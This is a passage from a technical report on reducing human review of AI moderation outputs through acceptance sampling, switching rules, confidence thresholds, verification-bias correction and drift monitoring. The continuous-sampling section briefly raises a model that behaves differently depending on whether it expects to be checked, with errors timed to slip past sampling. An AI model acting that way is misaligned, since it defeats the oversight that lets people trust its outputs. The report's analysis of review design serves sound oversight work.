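When several reviewers judge the same sample blind, the result depends on how the team combines their answers. Maisano and colleagues compare a majority vote with a unanimity rule, under which an item passes only if every inspector passes it. They find that a majority vote works well even with moderate to high error rates, while unanimity is far too strict unless inspectors make very few errors.

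Suppose three reviewers each catch 70% of errors and wrongly mark 1% of correct outputs, independently. If an output passes only when all three approve it, the team would accept only 28% of batches with 1% errors. With a majority vote, it would accept 98% of them, but also 27% of batches with 5% errors, compared with 19% for a single reviewer. The vote accepts more of these bad batches, even though it catches more errors, because it removes nearly all the false alarms that helped the single reviewer reject them. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the vote will catch fewer than this calculation assumes.

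A team can also compensate for missed errors by enlarging the sample, if it has used planted errors to measure *d*, the share of errors its reviewers catch. If reviewers raise no false alarms, dividing the sample size by *d* and keeping the same acceptance number restores the original curve. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors would need to check about 920 messages per batch instead of 125. If blind review raised their detection rate to 70%, about 180 would be enough.

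## Rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced checking

A sampling plan applies the same test to every batch. The moderation team in the worked example would check 125 passed messages per batch whether the last fifty batches were nearly perfect or half of them had failed. Switching rules use that record to move a team to lighter checking after a long run of good batches and to heavier checking after a few bad ones. They are the closest thing in factory inspection to a formal test of when a good record justifies less review.

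### The rules in the 1989 standard

The 1989 American standard has three levels of inspection. For the team's batches of just under 2,000 messages, with an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 1%, the plans are:

| Level | Messages checked | Errors allowed in an accepted batch | Errors that reject the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 125 | 0 to 2 | 3 or more |
| Normal | 125 | 0 to 3 | 4 or more |
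| Reduced | 50 | 0 to 3, but 2 or 3 also end reduced inspection | 4 or more |

Inspection starts at the normal level. The US Department of Defense sets these rules for changing it:

- **Normal to tightened.** Inspectors reject two batches within any five in a row. Only a batch's first inspection counts, so a batch that someone corrected and resubmitted doesn't affect the tally.
- **Tightened to normal.** Inspectors accept five batches in a row.
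- **Tightened to a stop.** The number of batches rejected during one spell of tightened inspection reaches five. Sampling can't resume until someone has taken corrective action, and it resumes at the tightened level.
- **Normal to reduced.** Four conditions must all hold. The last ten batches were on normal inspection and all passed, the total number of errors in their samples is within a limit given in a table, production is steady, and the people in charge want to reduce inspection.
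- **Reduced to normal.** Any one of four events is enough: a rejected batch, a marginal result, irregular or delayed production, or any other condition that warrants the change.

At this AQL, the table allows seven errors in the 1,250 messages that make up ten normal samples. A marginal result falls between the reduced plan's acceptance and rejection numbers, which here means two or three errors in 50 messages. The team still accepts that batch but inspects the next one at the normal level.

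The rules apply separately to each class of defect, so a moderation team could be on reduced inspection for spam and tightened inspection for scams in the same week.

### Why lighter checking is hard to earn and easy to lose

An accepted batch is weak evidence that a model is good, but a rejected batch is fairly strong evidence that it isn't. The model in the worked example is wrong on 0.83% of the messages it passes. Normal inspection accepts 98% of its batches, compared with 76% for a model that is wrong on 2%, so an acceptance is only 1.3 times as likely with the better model. Normal inspection rejects 2.1% of the better model's batches and 24% of the worse model's, so a rejection is more than 11 times as likely with the worse model. It takes nine or ten acceptances to balance the evidence from one rejection.

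If the team tightens inspection when nothing is wrong, it reads about 120 more messages per batch on average, whereas relaxing inspection when something is wrong leaves violations up. ISO's international standard makes the same distinction by treating tightening as an automatic protection for the consumer and reduction as an incentive that the responsible authority may choose to offer.

Ten accepted batches alone would be too easy a test, so there is also a limit on total errors. The table shows how often a model with a constant error rate would pass each test in any given ten batches.

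| Error rate among passed messages | All ten batches accepted | No more than seven errors in 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 98% | 87% |
| 0.83% (worked example) | 81% | 19% |
| 1% | 68% | 7% |
| 1.5% | 28% | 0.2% |

A model with an error rate 1.5 times the AQL would get ten acceptances in a row more than a quarter of the time, but it would almost never stay within the limit on total errors. The model in the worked example usually exceeds that limit too, even though its error rate is within the AQL. Under these rules, a model that meets the AQL is entitled to normal inspection, and its error rate has to be well below the AQL to qualify for reduced inspection.

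### What happens when the base rate rises

Smaller samples make a bad batch harder to notice. The next table compares the three plans, and its last column shows how often a batch on reduced inspection would trigger a return to normal inspection.

| Error rate in the batch | Tightened plan accepts | Normal plan accepts | Reduced plan accepts | Reduced inspection ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 3% |
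| 1% | 87% | 96% | 99.8% | 9% |
| 2% | 54% | 76% | 98% | 26% |
| 4.3% | 9% | 21% | 83% | 64% |

The last row shows the week when a campaign raises the base rate to 10% and the model misses 400 violations. Normal inspection would accept about a fifth of the batches, and reduced inspection would accept 83%. The marginal-result rule partly compensates, because a batch with 4.3% errors has a 64% chance of producing at least two errors in the sample, which restores normal inspection for the next batch.

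Over the whole week, a team that began on normal inspection and tightened when the rules required it would leave about 60 of the 400 missed violations in place. (The earlier figure of 80 did not account for tightening.) A team that began on reduced inspection would leave about 145, but in an ordinary week it would sample 250 messages instead of 625.

The team could also return to normal inspection before it samples anything. The rules require this when production becomes irregular, and in this campaign the number of messages the model flags rises from 316 to 780 a week. If the team treats a jump of that size as irregular production, it can inspect even the first bad batch at the normal level. A fall in flags should also count, because it can mean that the model is missing more violations, as in the earlier example of less common languages.

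Finding a bad batch also casts doubt on the ones just before it. If three of 50 sampled code changes are defective, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post on applying these methods to AI agents, recommends reviewing the rest of the batch and auditing recently accepted work from the same workflow. Stored messages are easier to recheck than goods that have left the factory. At an error rate of 4.3%, there is about a 95% chance that rereading the two previous batches would cover every bad batch that had been accepted.

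### How the rules behave over a long period

*Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) calculates the effects of the switching rules when the error rate never changes. It uses the 1963 edition, which had the same levels but a different rule for stopping. The table gives the paper's results for the team's plan. The share of batches on reduced inspection follows from the paper's average sample sizes.

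| Constant error rate | Average sample | Batches on reduced inspection | Batches rejected | Average number of batches before sampling stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68 | 76% | 0.1% | about 7 million |
| 0.75% | 99 | 35% | 1.0% | 28,432 |
| 1% | 117 | 11% | 3.7% | 1,314 |
| 2% | 125 | 0% | 34.5% | 23 |
| 4% | 125 | 0% | 84.5% | 13 |

The rules reduce checking mainly for models with error rates far below the AQL. At an error rate of 0.5%, the average sample is just over half the normal size, but at 1% it is only 6% smaller than normal. The rules are also good at ending sampling when it is no longer appropriate. With five batches a week, a model at the AQL would take about five years to trigger the stopping rule, while a model with twice that error rate would take under five weeks. Any model that makes errors will trigger it eventually, even if only by chance.

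Under the 1963 rule, the US Department of Defense called for a stop after ten consecutive batches on tightened inspection, however many passed. The 1989 rule counts rejections, so it leads to a stop sooner when quality is very poor. At an error rate of 4.3%, tightened inspection rejects 91% of batches, so five rejections take an average of five or six batches.

The procedure that replaces sampling after a stop depends on the organisation. In Brown and Rutemiller's example, a manufacturer halts production to make adjustments and then has to check the next several batches in full. A moderation team would normally return to reading every passed message.

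One of Brown and Rutemiller's cost examples also supports Deming's objection to sampling when the error rate is stable and known. In the example, 4% of items are defective, and each defect costs $10 to replace if inspectors find it and $30 if it turns up later. The scheme costs $1.36 per item and full inspection costs $1.60. They don't give the cost of no inspection, but it would be 4% of $30, or $1.20 per item, which is less than either.

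### Skipping whole batches

In January 2026 ISO published the third edition of ISO 2859-1, replacing the 1999 edition. The main addition is skip-lot inspection, under which a team accepts some batches without checking their contents. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, describes it as another step in the switching rules that may save resources. A separate ISO standard previously covered skip-lot inspection.

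According to the final draft from ISO, a team can start skipping batches when the sampling results for the ten preceding batches meet set criteria. It then inspects two batches in five, chosen at random. A fixed pattern could let a producer learn which batches would not be inspected.

To qualify, the producer needs a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective quality controls as well as good results, and someone must assess separately whether the product is suitable. The standard also covers disqualification and the return from skipping to normal inspection. For a moderation team, the producer would be the company or department that maintains the model, and the product would be one version of the model doing one task. Vandenbemden notes that the term "supplier" in the revised rules includes internal suppliers, which would cover a model that a company built for its own use.

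Skipping batches suits factories better than AI review. Suppose the team uses the normal plan on two batches in five and skips the rest, which averages 50 checks per batch, the same as reduced inspection. The team is slower to discover a problem when it skips, because it inspects nothing in most batches. If only a rejected batch ends skipping, the team accepts an average of 2.2 bad batches before it returns to normal inspection, compared with 1.3 under the reduced plan. This happens even though the team is less likely to accept the first bad batch when the campaign begins (68% with skipping, 83% under the reduced plan).

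A factory may still prefer to skip some shipments because opening one or setting up a test has a fixed cost. Drawing 50 messages from a database takes almost no work beyond the review itself, so a moderation team that has time for 50 checks per batch should usually spread them over every batch.

### Requiring a cause as well as good results

*MIL-STD-1916*, a later American military standard, has similar switching rules with two useful additions. Inspectors can leave tightened inspection only after the cause of the defects has been corrected and five batches in a row have passed. They can move to reduced inspection only if the government considers the contractor's quality system satisfactory, and they must return to normal inspection if the contractor loses that approval, even if no batch has failed.

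The requirement to correct the cause guards against returning to normal inspection by luck. A model with a 1.5% error rate passes tightened inspection 71% of the time, so it has an 18% chance of passing five times in a row without any improvement. Under the 1989 rules, the team would then return to normal inspection with the fault still there. The extra requirement makes particular sense for AI because errors often share a cause that engineers can find, such as a slang term the model doesn't recognise.

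Approval of the quality system is harder to translate, because it depends on judgment. At a minimum, the organisation that maintains the model should test each change before release and tell the review team about it. Without that notice, the team can't tell when its record describes a model no longer in use.

### Sampling a continuous stream

Many AI systems produce a steady stream of outputs with no natural batches. Harold Dodge's 1943 plan for this situation, CSP-1, needs only two numbers, *i* and *f*. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction *f* of the items. At the first defect, the inspector goes back to checking everything.

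If *p* is the error rate, the chance that *i* items in a row are correct is (1 − *p*)^*i*. Over a long period, the share of items that the inspector checks is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)^*i*),

and the error rate that remains is *p* × (1 − *F*), provided that the inspector corrects every error found.

Suppose the moderation team sets *i* at 100 and *f* at 5%. In an ordinary week *p* is 0.83%, and the chance of 100 correct judgments in a row is 0.436. Then

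*F* = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.436) = 0.108,

so the team reads about 1,040 of the 9,684 passed messages and leaves about 71 of the 80 missed violations. In the campaign week, *p* rises to 4.3% and the chance of 100 correct judgments in a row falls to 0.012. *F* becomes 0.82. The team reads about 7,500 of the 9,220 passed messages and leaves about 74 of 400 violations.

These results are close to those of the normal batch plan without switching, which required about 800 checks in an ordinary week and 7,400 in the campaign week. Both plans have an average outgoing quality limit of about 1.5%. CSP-1 reacts sooner because a single error brings back full checking, without waiting for a batch to finish. But it also brings back full checking after chance errors that don't reflect a drop in quality. In an ordinary week, after each error found during sampling, the team has to read an average of about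 156 messages in a row before it can sample again. That work is awkward to staff because nobody knows in advance which hours will need it.

Dodge's limit assumes that the process is in statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines this as a constant probability of error, with each item's result independent of the others. Moderation often violates both conditions, since a campaign changes the error rate and sends many similar messages together. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but the limit is different.

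That limit can be much worse. Suppose the team samples by checking one random message in each block of 20. In the worst case, the model makes no errors while the team checks everything, then gets all 20 messages wrong in the first block after sampling begins. The team finds one error and misses 19, reads 100 correct messages in a row, and returns to sampling as the next bad block begins. Nineteen errors remain in every 120 messages, or about 16%. Derman and colleagues therefore proposed changes to what the inspector does after finding a defect.

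An ordinary production fault would hardly ever follow that pattern by accident. All the schemes in this section assume that the model behaves the same whether or not it expects to be checked.

### Applying the rules to AI review

Inspectors can use past batches to judge new ones only if the same process produced both. ISO's standard applies separately to each producer or production process. The factory terms translate to AI review roughly as follows.

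| Factory term | Equivalent in AI review |
|---|---|
| One production process | One version of the model, with one prompt, one policy and one source of cases |
| Steady production | The volume of cases, the flag rate and the mix of languages stay within their usual range |
| Corrective action | Engineers fix the model, the prompt or the data it receives, then test the fix on cases they did not use to develop it |
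| Responsible authority | A named person who can refuse to reduce review even when the results allow it |

A new model version, a new prompt or a new source of cases should be treated as a new process. It starts again on normal inspection, and the ten batches accepted under the old version no longer count. The same applies when a company extends a model to another country or product, however good the model's record elsewhere.

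Frequent model updates limit how much review an organisation can save. The moderation team produces about 20 batches a month. If it receives a new model version every month, at least the first ten batches after each update need normal inspection, so the average sample can't fall below about 88 messages. This saves at most 30% compared with normal inspection, whereas permanent reduced inspection would save 60%. With an update every two weeks, the team would never reach reduced inspection.

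Many small prompt changes are harmless, but a team can't tell which ones by the length of the edit, so even a small change can justify starting again. For teams that object, a reasonable compromise is to run the new version on the last ten batches before releasing it and have people check random samples of what it passes. If those samples meet the usual conditions, the team has the same amount of evidence without the two-week wait. This departs from the written rules, and it does not work when the cases themselves have changed, because old batches contain none of the new kind.

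The team also has to decide who pays for a rejected batch. ISO's stated aim is to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep quality at least as good as the AQL. When the producer is a model, that pressure has to fall on the people who maintain it. If the moderation department pays for reading every rejected batch, rejections give the model's developers little reason to improve it. ISO recognises that the producer and consumer can be departments of one company. In that case, managers could charge the extra reading to the developers' budget.

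Inattentive reviewers do more damage under switching rules than under a fixed plan, because the errors they miss count as good results and help the model qualify for lighter checking. Suppose reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, and the model is wrong on 4.3% of the messages it passes. The model would still meet the conditions for reduced inspection on accepted batches and total errors in about 54% of ten-batch periods. During reduced inspection, each batch would have a less than 4% chance of returning the team to the normal level, compared with 64% if reviewers caught every error. A team should therefore measure its reviewers' detection rate with planted errors before using their results to reduce checking, and keep measuring it during reduced inspection.

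## Ending review only where the model is confident

Switching rules change how many outputs people check, but they treat all outputs in a batch alike. Many models give a confidence score with each output, and a team can use it to choose which outputs to check. In selective review, people review only the outputs below a confidence threshold. Texas scores school essays this way, as a later section describes.

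In the stratified sampling example, suppose people read only the 316 flagged messages and the 1,000 low-confidence ones, which contain 60 of the 80 violations the model missed. They then read 1,316 messages a week instead of 10,000, and the other 20 missed violations go unread. Coverage, the share of cases the model decides without a person, is 8,684 / 10,000, or about 87%.

### What a confidence score has to do

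A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. LLM judges are often overconfident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human majority on 72% of pairs, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points.

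A team that wants 90% agreement therefore can't just set the threshold at 90% confidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tried this in *SCOPE* with four open models on MT-Bench, another set of paired chatbot answers. The models disagreed with people on 18% to 25% of the comparisons above the threshold, when the limit was 10%.

To be useful, confidence scores must also rank right answers above wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't ensure. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 97% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't use its scores to find the 3% that are wrong. When Badshah and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to state its confidence as a number, the result was better calibrated than their own measure, with an average error of 11 points against 17. But a right judgment had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 45% of the time (counting ties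 as half), which is worse than a coin toss. With their own measure, which averages the model's preference over both orders of the two answers, the figure was 78%.

### Choosing the threshold

Jung and colleagues choose a threshold using human-labelled cases. Their procedure works even if the model is overconfident:

1. Decide the lowest acceptable agreement rate for unreviewed outputs, and how sure to be of it.
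2. Draw a random sample of outputs and have people judge them, blind where possible.
3. List the thresholds to test, from highest to lowest, before looking at the labels.
4. At each threshold, count the sampled outputs above it and the disagreements among them, and calculate the exact upper bound on the disagreement rate.
5. Stop when the bound first exceeds the limit, and use the last threshold that passed.

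Suppose the moderation team keeps reviewing every flagged message and wants 95% confidence that the model is right on at least 99% of the passed messages nobody reads. Blind reviewers label 1,000 random passed messages and find eight violations.

| Confidence threshold | Sampled messages above it | Violations among them | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 0 | 0.60% | Pass |
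| 98% | 700 | 1 | 0.68% | Pass |
| 95% | 900 | 2 | 0.70% | Pass |
| 90% | 950 | 5 | 1.10% | Fail, so stop |
| None | 1,000 | 8 | 1.44% | Not tested |

The team sets the threshold at 95% and stops reading about nine tenths of the passed messages. If it repeated the whole procedure with new samples, at most 5% of the thresholds it chose would leave a true disagreement rate above 1%.

A sample of 1,000 is enough here because errors are rare among the confident messages (20 in 8,684, or 0.23%). Showing that all passed messages meet the same limit would have taken about 19,000 checks. But a 1% limit would allow about 86 violations among the 8,684 confident messages, more than the 80 the model missed in total.

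Testing many thresholds usually increases the chance that one will pass by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves that testing them in a fixed order avoids this problem if the team sets the order without looking at the labelled data and stops at the first failure. If the team instead searched 50 thresholds for the best one, the simplest correction would require 99.9% confidence at each, and no threshold in the table would pass.

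Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) face this difficulty in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Their method needs two thresholds because a judge that is unsure searches the web and tries again before leaving the case to a person. Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main method searches for the best pair, so they also report a version with the stricter correction.

The list also needs to start at a threshold that enough sampled messages reach. If it began at 99.9% and only 100 sampled messages scored that high, the upper bound would be about 3% even with no violations, and the procedure would stop without finding a threshold. The team can avoid this by looking at the scores of unlabelled messages before choosing where to start. If no threshold passes from a sensible starting point, people should keep reading everything.

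SCOPE's easier test requires the limit times the number of accepted cases, minus the disagreements, to be at least 1. For all 1,000 sampled messages this is 10 − 8 = 2, so the team could stop reading passed messages altogether. But SCOPE limits the error rate only on average over many possible labelled samples. A team with an unlucky sample can exceed the limit, and the method gives no estimate of how often that will happen. An organisation that plans to label one sample and act on it for months should prefer the stricter procedure.

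### How often the guarantee held

Jung and colleagues used their procedure in a method called cascaded selective evaluation. A cheap model judges each case first, and the case moves to a stronger model only if the cheap model's confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the case gets no automatic verdict, and an organisation would send it to a person. To measure a model's confidence, they showed it examples of several annotators' choices and averaged its predictions across these "simulated annotators".

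They aimed to reach each target with 90% probability, using 392 to 500 labelled cases. They repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data into labelled cases and test cases. The last two columns show how often agreement on the test cases reached the target, for the cascade and for GPT-4 with the threshold simply set at the target.

| Data | Target agreement | Cascade's coverage | Cascade met target | GPT-4 met target |
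|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of posts) | 90% | 56% | 91% | 42% |
| Chatbot Arena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63% | 91% | 0.1% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers, ties allowed) | 80% | 43% | 90% | 2% |

The guarantee held about as often as it should, but people would still have had to judge 37% to 57% of the cases. A simpler method skips the upper bound and chooses the lowest threshold at which disagreement in the labelled sample is under the limit. With GPT-4, this method gave similar coverage but met the targets in only 48% to 57% of splits.

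The cases left over were also harder for people. On Chatbot Arena, 82% of annotators on average chose the majority answer in these cases, compared with 90% in the cases the models judged. An organisation may therefore need more than one reviewer for each case it sends to people.

Later tests were less reassuring. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to rank a judge's answers by how likely people were to agree with them. They used it in two cascades, both ending with GPT-OSS-120B, and aimed for 85% agreement with 90% probability.

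| Data | Coverage, Llama 8B then Qwen 72B | Met target | Coverage, Mistral 7B then Llama 70B | Met target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38% | 95% | 55% | 82% |
| HH-RLHF | 37% | 52% | 47% | 43% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56% | 93% | 85% | 78% |
| TL;DR | 48% | 79% | 59% | 64% |

Only two of the eight results reached the intended 90%, and simulated annotators did worse in all eight. On HH-RLHF, a set of answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, cascades that used the judges' own probabilities as confidence did not meet the target in any of the 1,000 splits.

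Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues works for any order fixed in advance. A poor ranking should make the procedure stop early and reduce coverage, without breaking the guarantee. Bad luck can't explain a failure in every split either. Because the splits were random, the labelled and test cases should have been alike. Some departure from the strict procedure seems likelier, such as continuing past a threshold that had failed. Whatever the cause, an organisation should test its own procedure on held-back labelled cases before relying on the theorem.

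*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that pick the best of 5 to 20 answers. With so many options, the judge's confidence is a poorer guide to whether people would agree with its pick. The method first makes a shortlist that, at least 90% of the time, contains the answer people prefer. It then picks from the shortlist only when the judge is confident enough to be right at least 90% of the time when the shortlist contains the preferred answer. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This also assumes that the shortlist becomes more reliable as the judge's confidence rises.

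With ten answers to choose from, the method met the target in 90% to 97% of splits and covered 34% to 72% of cases, depending on the judge, the data and the confidence measure. A single threshold met the target in only 48% to 79% of splits, but some of the single-threshold failure rates conflict with other figures in the paper. For GPT-OSS-120B on HH-RLHF, agreement under the best single-threshold method averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Fewer than 9% of splits could have fallen below 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Li and colleagues report about 21%, so the benefit of the shortlist may be smaller than it looks.

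### Limits of the guarantee

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across all unreviewed cases, so, as with an overall agreement rate, some groups can do worse. The error rate could be 0.23% across all confident messages but 3% in less common languages. A team that wants the limit to hold in each language needs a separate labelled sample and threshold for each.

The guarantee also holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by labelling answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, with users and questions drawn from the same source. Agreement still met the targets in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. In Fiedler's biology test, a judge's agreement with the answer key was about 20 points lower for one model's answers than for another's to the same questions.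 Spammers who write messages to look harmless can raise both the model's confidence and its error rate. A new version of the model may also give different scores to the same messages.

The procedure limits disagreement with the people who supplied the labels, and those people can be wrong. If the reviewers had seen the model's answers and noticed only one of the eight violations, the upper bound for all 1,000 messages would have been 0.47%, below the true rate of 0.83%. Because of that bound, the team would have stopped reading passed messages altogether.

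Finally, a threshold sends low-confidence errors to human reviewers but lets high-confidence errors through. The 20 violations left in the worked example are all high-confidence errors. A model may make such an error because its training data lacked a slang term, and raising the threshold from 95% to 98% may do little to catch it.

### Verification bias

Selective review also changes what the agreement rate measures, because people now see mostly the difficult cases. The table compares the model's results on all 10,000 messages with its results on the 1,316 that people read.

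| | All messages | Messages people read |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97.2% | 80.5% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 67% |
| Specificity | 98% | 83% |

The agreement rate drops by almost 17 points, although the model hasn't changed. A manager might conclude that the model had broken and return to full review unnecessarily.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a campaign replaces 480 harmless messages in the confident group with violations. The model now misses 560 of 680 violations, and its overall agreement falls to 92.4%. Every figure in the right-hand column stays the same, because nobody reads the messages in the confident group.

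Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have the second test that shows whether they are ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan has a sensitivity of 50/55 = 91% and a specificity of 35/60 = 58%.

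Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, the first for this problem according to *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025). As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it uses the proportions found among checked cases to estimate how many unchecked cases have the condition. For each test result,

estimated number with the condition = all cases with that result × share with the condition among those checked.

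The estimated number of people with the condition is 100 × 50/75 = 66.7 among those with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 66.7 / (66.7 + 50) = 57%, down from 91%. The corrected specificity is 350 / (350 + 33.3) = 91%, up from 58%.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. That is doubtful for normal scans, since a doctor who orders a biopsy after one probably has another reason to suspect cancer. If so, the corrected sensitivity is too low.

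The moderation team would make a similar error if it treated all passed messages as one group. People read only the low-confidence ones, 6% of which are violations. Applying 6% to all 9,684 passed messages gives 581 missed violations and a sensitivity of 17%, when the true figures are 80 missed violations and 60%. The team has to treat the confident messages as a separate group. But if nobody has checked any of them, the team doesn't know what proportion are violations and can't calculate the correction.

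### Auditing the confident outputs

The team therefore needs to audit a random sample of the confident messages for as long as selective review continues. Suppose people check 500 of them a week and find one violation. The estimate for the whole group is 8,684 × 1/500 ≈ 17, which makes 77 missed violations in total and a sensitivity of 120/197 ≈ 61%. The weekly load rises to 1,816 messages, less than a fifth of the original 10,000.

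The audit sample has to be random. Messages that users report can't replace it, because people are more likely to report a violation than a harmless message. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulated a similar system for medical records, in which people reviewed every patient the algorithm flagged and a sample of the rest. Ignoring the unequal chances of review caused substantial bias, and accounting for them removed nearly all of it. When the chance of review also depended on whether the patient really had the condition, the estimates of sensitivity were biased downwards.

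One week's audit gives only a rough answer. One violation in a sample of 500 is compatible with none to about 96 violations in the confident group, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 43% to 67%. About 30% of the time, the sample would contain no violations, and the correction would then treat the confident group as free of errors. The full title of the paper with the cancer example warns that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as is usual with a good model. The team should report the upper bound as well as the estimate, and combine several weeks of audits if the model and the cases haven't changed.

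Audit messages should be mixed into the ordinary queue, with the model's answers hidden, so that reviewers cannot tell which messages the model confidently passed. Mixing may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because about one message in ten in the combined queue is a violation, compared with one in 434 among the confident messages alone.

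## Detecting drift after review has been cut

Once a team stops reviewing most of a model's outputs, it needs the remaining checks to detect when the evidence that justified the cut is out of date. With fewer checks, the team takes longer to notice. The delay can run to weeks, and the team can estimate it before reducing review.

### Telling three kinds of drift apart

The measured error rate can change when the incoming cases, the model, its prompt, or the reviewers' standards change. A random audit sample can't separate these causes, because each one affects how often reviewers and the model disagree. To help separate them, the team can keep a fixed reference set of old cases with settled answers, run it through the current model on a schedule, and mix the same cases into the reviewers' queue.

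| What changed | Disagreement in the random sample | Model's answers on the fixed set | Reviewers' answers on the fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming cases | Usually rises | Same | Same |
| Model or prompt | Rises or falls | Change | Same |
| Reviewers' standards | Rises or falls | Same | Change |

The fixed set can't replace the random sample. Old cases contain none of this month's slang, so a model can still do well on them while missing most of a new campaign. The settled answers also go out of date when the policy changes, and experts then have to relabel the set.

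Reviewer drift is easy to mistake for an improvement in the model, because agreement rises when reviewers catch fewer errors. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates reviewers of abusive tweets whose accuracy changes as they work, including some who warm up and then tire. In each simulation the reviewer is better than the model at some points and worse at others. These accuracy curves are invented, so an organisation can't use them to estimate how fast its own reviewers drift. It can measure that by mixing old cases into the queue, provided that reviewers don't recognise them.

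### Model changes that nobody announces

Many organisations rent a model through an API, a connection to the supplier's servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that suppliers update the model's weights, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the address customers use.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to models at 189 such addresses and recorded the probabilities of the first token (a word or part of one) in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per address per year. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, where customers might expect the most stability. Two suppliers answered questions about suspected changes but declined to give details, so none of the 37 is confirmed. A small shift in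 probabilities also need not alter any verdict. But the test costs only about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so it is a cheap way to learn when the reference set needs rescoring. It works only where the supplier reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the addresses they tried on one large gateway.

When the model version does change, the scores usually change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models that marked the same Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. The average mark changed in all five pairs, by 19 to 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched to it between one year's students and the next would have reported a large drop in writing quality that never happened. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would detect each of the four larger changes at least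 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change would take about 100 essays.

An average score can also hide a serious failure, in which a model gives nearly every output the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how old and new versions of three models score research proposals. After Mistral-Small went from version 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of its scores were the same number, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal. The average alone would have suggested only that the model had become more lenient. The new version didn't have this problem with code reviews, so a reference set has to come from the organisation's own task.

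To detect drift, a team also needs a large enough reference set and has to rescore it often enough. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a monitor that mixes human-labelled cases into a stream of chatbot answers scored by an LLM judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled cases, and one rescored for every five items in the stream, the monitor detected the replacement in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. With 50 cases, and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the replacement in only four of 60 runs. When Li simulated a larger change in the judge under the lighter schedule, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

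A moderation team's test set should contain far more violations than a random sample would. If the model goes from catching 60% of violations to catching 50%, about 20 verdicts change in a set with 200 violations. A random sample of 400 messages would contain only about eight violations, so the same decline would change less than one verdict on average.

### The p-chart and the CUSUM

The team depends on its random sample to detect drift in the incoming cases, and it needs a rule for deciding when a run of errors is due to more than chance. Factories have used two kinds of chart for this.

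Walter Shewhart's p-chart plots the share of errors in each period's sample. If *p̄* is the usual error rate and *n* is the sample size, the chart signals a change when the share exceeds

upper limit = *p̄* + 3 × √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*).

In the worked example, 0.83% of passed messages are violations in an ordinary week. With 50 checks a day, or 350 a week, the alarm limit is 2.3%, so eight errors in a week raise an alarm. In the campaign week, when the violation rate rises to 4.3%, the team would get an alarm more than 98% of the time. With 10 checks a day, or 70 a week, the limit is 4.1%, so three errors raise an alarm. The team would then miss the campaign in its first week 41% of the time, and about 2% of ordinary weeks would set off a false alarm.

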